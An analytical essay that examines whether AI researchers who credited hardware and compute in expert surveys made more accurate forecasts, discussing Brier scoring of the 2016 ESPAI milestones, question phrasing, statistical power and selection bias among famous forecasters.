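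Events since 2022 support the higher rating for algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' central estimate, algorithms have contributed about as much as compute, and the best models began to improve nearly twice as fast around April 2024. They connect this speedup with reasoning models, which were a change in method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the change was equivalent to using up to ten times more compute in the first stage of training.

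The same events don't support the lower rating for compute. Reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, and labs have put growing amounts into the reinforcement learning that produces them. Statistics on the first stage of training miss much of this, so they understate what compute now contributes. Spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to a November 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress and counts the compute used to run models as well as to train them.

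CSET's respondents therefore seem to have been wrong so far to move compute down their ranking, though not to move algorithms up. Many researchers in 2022 probably expected growth in compute to slow more than it did. A general prejudice against compute is a less likely explanation, since respondents in 2018 had overestimated its growth.

CSET asked about the decade to 2032, and more than half of it remains. Anthropic's spending can't keep growing fourfold a year until then, since five more years at that rate would take it above the annual output of the US economy. If compute grows more slowly, its contribution will shrink, and respondents may turn out to be right about the decade as a whole. But slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress if the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

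## Did researchers who rated hardware highly forecast better?

There seems to be no published analysis of whether researchers who gave hardware more credit made more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts has released individual answers that would let someone test this, but so few people answered the hardware part of the halving question that only a fairly strong relationship would show up.

The nearest existing studies cover when people expected advanced AI, not whether they were right. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents who ticked faster hardware expected HLMI at about the same time as the rest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) tested whether gender, seniority, citations, question phrasing or undergraduate region predicted when respondents to the 2016 ESPAI expected HLMI. (ESPAI defines HLMI more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every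 task better and more cheaply than human workers.) Region had the largest effect, with people who had studied in North America expecting to wait nearly three times as long as people who had studied in Asia. The survey also asked about hardware, but the analysis did not include those answers.

### A hardware weight for each respondent

Testing this requires a measure of how strongly each person favours hardware over other inputs. One such measure is a hardware weight, which is the person's hardware answer minus the average of their other answers. Someone who wrote 60 for hardware, 50 for data and 40 for funding has a weight of 15. The weight is a better measure than the hardware answer alone because some people gave high numbers to everything, and a person who wrote 90 for all three has a weight of zero.

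In 2016 each person saw only three of the five parts, so their weight would depend partly on which parts they happened to see. Two people whose answers all matched that year's medians could have different weights. If the first saw hardware (50), researcher effort (30) and funding (40), their weight would be 15. If the second saw hardware, algorithms (50) and data (40), it would be 5. An analyst can remove this difference by subtracting each part's median from the answers for that part before calculating the weights.

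Respondents who misread the question are a bigger problem. If someone wrote how much progress would have remained, answers of 60, 50 and 40 become 40, 50 and 60, and the weight changes from 15 to −15. An analyst could leave out people who answered only 0 or 100, but that would still include anyone who made the same mistake with less extreme numbers.

The weight also measures only belief in cheaper hardware, so a researcher who attributed progress to bigger chip budgets could get a low weight despite believing strongly in compute.

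### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

In 2016, ESPAI asked when 32 milestones, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker, would be feasible. Each respondent got four at random. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 had happened by February 2023, while respondents' median answers implied that about nine would have. The medians' Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if all the dates had been 1.5 times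 further away or 1.5 times closer.

This was a respectable result, but giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. The respondents were right about roughly how many milestones would be reached. They also knew something about which ones, since the score was much worse, at 0.31, when Levermore shuffled the dates at random. But that knowledge only just made up for the confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

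The scoring method also worsened their scores. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. For writing simple Python programs, the median forecasts were a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, so the forecast counted as 10% after five and a half years. A straight line between the two points would give 24%. Six milestones that happened but were scored as 10% forecasts account for about 70% of the total penalty.

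Scores also depend on judgements about which milestones have been achieved. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, another version of Levermore's analysis, gives a score of 0.19, although the published medians and outcomes give 0.21. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the same milestones separately and counted writing a good high-school history essay as achieved, which Levermore had not. Changing that outcome raises the group's score from 0.21 to 0.24. For a respondent who forecast only four milestones and gave the essay a 10% chance, it would raise the score by 0.20.

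### Adjusting for the phrasing of the question

Levermore scored only the half of respondents who gave the number of years until each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that each milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Nobody could score their ten-year answers in 2023, because the ten years didn't end until May and June 2026.

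The table compares the two groups on six milestones, using medians from AI Impacts. The years in which AI reached the first five are Alexander's judgements.

| Milestone | Date given for a 50% chance | Probability given for ten years | Year reached | Brier score of the ten-year answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 90% | 2019 | 0.01 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 65% | 2022 | 0.12 |
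| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | 2021 | 0.25 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2026 | 30% | 2022 | 0.49 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2023 | 0.56 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | By 2026 | 0.90 |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with similar problems. A milestone was feasible if a lab could reach it within a year, so it is reasonable to count the Putnam milestone as met by the deadline.

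All six milestones in the table happened, so someone who answered 100% every time would get a perfect score on them. A proper test must also include milestones that AI didn't reach. Alexander points out that respondents were 90% sure AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, but it still couldn't in 2023.

The essay forecasts show how much phrasing matters. Alexander found it astonishing that the 2016 respondents had predicted the right year, 2023, but only the group asked for dates did. The group asked for probabilities put the chance at 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which amounts to a date of 2036. If people with high hardware weights happened to be asked for dates more often, they would look like better forecasters of essays only because of the phrasing.

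The group that gave probabilities was more pessimistic about essays but more optimistic about transcribing speech, so a single correction would not work for all milestones. It is better to compare each person only with others who forecast the same milestone under the same phrasing. For instance, someone who gave the essay a 45% chance within ten years scored 0.30, which is 0.26 better than the median answer in their group. Averaging these differences over a person's four milestones also corrects for the luck of getting easy or hard ones.

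### The mathematics milestones

Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, by 2050. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, on 20 November 2026, three years and a month after the survey. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

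A Brier score needs a probability for a particular deadline, so a 50% date is not enough to calculate one. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within 27 years means about an 8% chance in the first three. (The same assumption gives 11% for HLMI by 2027, close to the survey's actual forecast of 10%.) A forecast of 8% for something that happened scores 0.85, which is very bad.

However, the survey's milestone required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans". In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict judge could therefore say that this proof doesn't count, which would give the same 8% forecast an excellent score of about 0.01 so far. The forecast was still almost certainly far too late, because it is hard to believe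 that AI will need until 2050 to do without the remaining human guidance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a question that left less room for dispute. Tetlock and Karger report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. The Riemann proof counts under that wording however much of the credit belongs to Alpöge, so a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16. That is a good score, but the experts probably didn't expect the event nearly so soon. With a constant yearly chance, 60% over 15 years means only about 6% in the first year. The Brier score doesn't penalize forecasters for being surprised by the date, because it depends only on whether the event happens by 2040.

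### What 64 people can reveal

In 2016, 64 people answered the hardware part, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.34 by the usual standard of statistical significance. With a correlation that size, differences in hardware weight would account for about 12% of the differences in accuracy, which is a lot for one opinion about the past. The test would miss a real correlation of 0.2 about two times out of three, and one of 0.1 nearly nine times out of ten.

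The usable sample is probably somewhat smaller than 64, because not everyone who answered the hardware part also forecast milestones. Only 24 to 52 people forecast each milestone, so comparisons among people who saw the same phrasing would often include 20 people or fewer.

Noise in both measures makes the problem worse. With only four milestones, one lucky guess can make a poor forecaster look good. If real skill accounted for a quarter of the differences in people's scores, and real opinion for half of the differences in their hardware weights, even a perfect correlation between skill and opinion would appear as only 0.35. A more plausible correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.18, which a sample of 64 people would usually be too small to detect. A null result would therefore be very weak evidence that skill and opinion are unrelated.

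Later surveys would help somewhat. If about 90 to 120 people answered the hardware part in 2022, an analyst could reliably detect correlations as small as about 0.25 to 0.29. AI Impacts had far more respondents in 2023, when each task received about 250 forecasts. With 300 answers to the hardware part, an analyst could reliably detect a correlation of 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take about 780 people. AI Impacts has published how many people saw and answered each question in 2023, so an analyst could work out the sample size before starting.

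Following the same people over time would be more informative, since it could show whether people who came to rate hardware more highly also changed their forecasts. AI Impacts gave repeat participants in 2022 the same questions they had received before, partly to allow such comparisons. But Alexander counts only 45 people who answered both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they received the hardware part as often as other participants did in 2016, about eight of them answered it.

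An analyst would also have to make many choices, such as which misreadings to exclude and whether the essay milestone was met in time. With so few people, some combination of choices would probably produce a striking result by chance. The analyst should therefore fix the rules and have someone else judge the milestones before looking at the hardware answers.

### Changes between surveys

Comparing whole surveys avoids the problem of small overlap between questions, but provides only three points in time. The table shows the hardware answers next to the combined forecasts. Full automation of labour means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

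| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss of progress from the slower fall in hardware costs | 50% | 60% | Largest of the five inputs |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later. If giving hardware more credit led people to expect HLMI sooner, the HLMI date should have moved more than that. Its large drop came in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, but hardware had already ranked first in 2022. Researchers seem to have responded to what the new systems could do, without needing to change their minds about what had caused past progress.

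This evidence is weak too. The 10-point rise in the hardware median could be chance. The average forecast could also hide individual changes if people who raised their opinion of hardware moved their dates much closer while others moved theirs further away. However, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports Zhang and colleagues' 2019 follow-up, found that 2016 respondents who answered again did not significantly change their HLMI forecasts. So there is little sign that the average hid large shifts, at least up to 2019.

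The 2022 respondents gave hardware a higher median rating than the 2016 respondents did, but their milestone forecasts were much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had happened earlier than the 2022 respondents' median date. For eight of the nine, they had thought there was less than a 10% chance of its happening so soon. They even gave 2027 as the date for World Series poker, which a program had mastered in 2019. It doesn't follow that rating hardware highly makes people worse at forecasting, and it would be just as weak an argument to credit the experts' better AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament to their higher expectations for spending on compute.

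### Why successful forecasters are weak evidence

Some well-known forecasters who stressed compute have done well, such as Cotra in AI Digest's survey for 2025. We usually hear about these forecasters because they turned out to be right, so their success is weak evidence that stressing compute improves forecasts, even though they explained their reasoning in advance.

Suppose 1,000 people make forecasts, half of them stress compute, and each has a 2% chance of being impressively right by luck. About 20 will succeed, including about 10 who stressed compute. Someone who interviews only those 10 will hear each of them credit their focus on compute, although it made no difference. To find out whether stressing compute helped, the interviewer would also need to consider the 10 who succeeded with other ideas and the 490 who stressed compute and failed.

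Some forecasts about compute and its effects were too high. In 2018, most of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents expected training compute to keep growing at a rate that proved impossible. The scenario *AI 2027* used projected growth in compute to describe very rapid progress, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that actual progress had been about 65% as fast. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but the best actual score at the end of that year was 80.9%. The scenario's forecasters may still prove more accurate than most, since few others expected progress anywhere near that fast. But the record is mixed, and whether it counts for or against stressing compute depends on which other forecasters are used for comparison.

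Grading famous forecasters also involves a lot of interpretation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that growth in effective compute made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks down the essay's claim that leading models would stay proprietary, but acknowledges that a narrower reading of the claim remains true. A fair comparison would start with everyone who had published forecasts with specific dates by a set time, such as 2020. One person, without knowing how the forecasts turned out, would rate how much each forecaster stressed compute. Someone else would score the forecasts without seeing those ratings.

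### Why early dates can look accurate

Even in a fair comparison, optimism could look like insight. AI has recently progressed faster than most researchers expected, so people who predicted early dates have done well whatever their reasons. Someone who expected rapid progress because chip prices were falling would get the same score as someone who chose the same date out of faith in neural networks or a general enthusiasm for technology.

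Regional differences could also make a simple test misleading. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. If HLMI arrives in the 2030s, the first group's forecasts will have been closer, but that wouldn't show that studying in Asia helps people understand AI progress. If that group also rated hardware more highly, the test would link high hardware ratings to better forecasts, even if the ratings didn't reflect a better understanding. An analyst would therefore have to adjust for region as well as phrasing.

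People may also answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current state of the technology. Alexander connects this with Platt's Law, which says that forecasters always seem to place advanced AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half of the six years that had passed. Someone who always says "seven years" will be exactly right about essays if surveyed in 2016 and far too late if surveyed in 2022.

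The timing of the scoring can favour early dates as well. A milestone counts as reached as soon as it happens, but a forecast that AI will reach it by 2032 can't fail until 2032. Alexander's count of nine milestones early and none late in the 2022 survey has this problem, because the earliest median date in that survey was 2024 and so no milestone could have been late in 2023. Scorers can correct for this by estimating the probability each person gave that AI would reach each milestone by the day of scoring, and counting every milestone not reached by then as a failure.

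A better sign of insight is getting the order of events right. Levermore and Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* both found that language and coding had advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly. Someone who expected fast progress in every field would have done well on language and coding but badly on games and robotics. Someone who understood what large amounts of compute and text could achieve might have put language early and robots late. An analyst could test whether respondents who rated hardware highly were more likely to do this, but most 2016 respondents could not be tested on robots, because only three of the 32 milestones involved physical work and about two thirds of respondents would have received none of them.
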